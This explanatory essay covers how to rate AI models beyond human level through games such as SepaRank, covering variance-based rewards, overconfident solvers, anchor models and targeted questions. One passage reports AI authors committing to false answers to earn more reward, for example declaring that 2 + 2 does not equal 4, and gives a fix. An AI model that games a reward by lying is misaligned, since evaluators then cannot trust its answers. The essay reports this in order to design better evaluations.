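In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) want to include questions that no program or judge can settle. Their companion post, *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, describes a game called SepaRank. One model asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Several other models, the solvers, each give a probability that this answer is "yes". A solver's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no"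 as 0. A solver that gives 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no".

The author gets a larger reward when the solvers' probabilities are further apart, as measured by their variance. The variance is 0.16 if half of the solvers give 90% and half give 10%, and zero if they all give 50%.

This rule guards against questions that are hard only because the author holds a secret. In a duel, an author could win by asking its rival to guess a number it has chosen or to factor the product of two secret primes. In SepaRank, sensible solvers would give a probability of 50% on any yes-or-no version of such a question, so the author would earn nothing.

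Han and colleagues tested 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting to save money. The results correlated at 0.94 with the models' average score on other benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 ranked highest and GPT-4o mini ranked last. However, when the questions were in ordinary language, many models next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate.

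The safeguard fails when solvers are overconfident. GPT-4o mini was on the wrong side of 50% in 40% of its answers, often with high confidence. Its average penalty was 0.388, whereas always answering 50% would have given a penalty of 0.25. An author can therefore earn a reward with questions that confuse only the weakest model, even though these don't help distinguish between the best models. Han and colleagues suggest choosing strong models as solvers more often, so that authors have to write questions that divide them instead.

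Authors can also score higher by lying. In one version of the game, authors asked what a short program would return, and 13% of the answers they committed to were false. False answers scored 2.4 times as much for authors as honest ones, and the highest scorer, GPT-5.5, was also the least honest. Solvers therefore had to predict the author's behaviour as well as the correct answer. After one author asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no", Qwen 3.7-Max decided to hedge by answering 50% on that author's questions.

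If a task involves a program, a designer can prevent this by running the code and using its actual output as the answer. This doesn't work for open-ended questions, which have no such output and were the reason for doing without a judge.

### What old models can and can't fix

All these ratings depend on which models take part. Marro and colleagues set the answerers' average strength to zero. If a ninth model with a strength of 4.5 joined their eight, the average would rise to 0.5. Resetting it to zero would lower each of the original eight models' ratings by 0.5, or about 87 Elo points, even though those models had not changed.

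The designer can solve this problem by including an anchor set, a few old models whose ratings stay fixed. Xu and colleagues used one such model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and fixed its rating at 1500 to compare different runs. Several anchors are safer, because if a single anchor does badly on a new batch of questions, every other rating shifts. With five, the designer can check whether the gaps between them stay the same.

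An anchor set also gives ratings a fixed unit over time, as long as the anchors still win sometimes. Once they almost never win, the designer has to add intermediate models as anchors, and each link in the resulting chain adds error. If four links each have an independent standard error of 40 points, the standard error of the whole chain is 80 points.

Old models also have to remain available. When Marro and colleagues repeated part of their experiment, they had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it had become obsolete. Models with downloadable weights are safer anchors because a designer can keep a copy. For CodeClash, a designer only needs to keep the programs that the old models wrote.

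Anchors are less help against questions that target one rival. SKATE, an earlier scheme by Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), encourages models to write questions that display their own strengths and expose the weaknesses of others. A model that discovers a rival mishandles leap years could ask only about leap years. Anchors can reveal this, because a question that several weak old models solve and one strong new model fails probably depends on a quirk of the strong model. Such questions are worth keeping because the weakness is real, but the designer can limit how much any one model's questions affect a rival's rating. Hiding the models' names from each other also makes targeting harder.

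Old models can do little about blind spots that all the models share, since they probably have the same ones and are worse at finding errors. Marro and colleagues point out that designers can instead rerun the old questions with newer, stronger critics, which may expose errors that every earlier critic missed. Designers can also mix in problems whose answers they know from another source, such as a formal proof, and count how many wrong answers the critics miss.

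Human-written opponents can connect CodeClash ratings to human ability, but only until a model beats them all.
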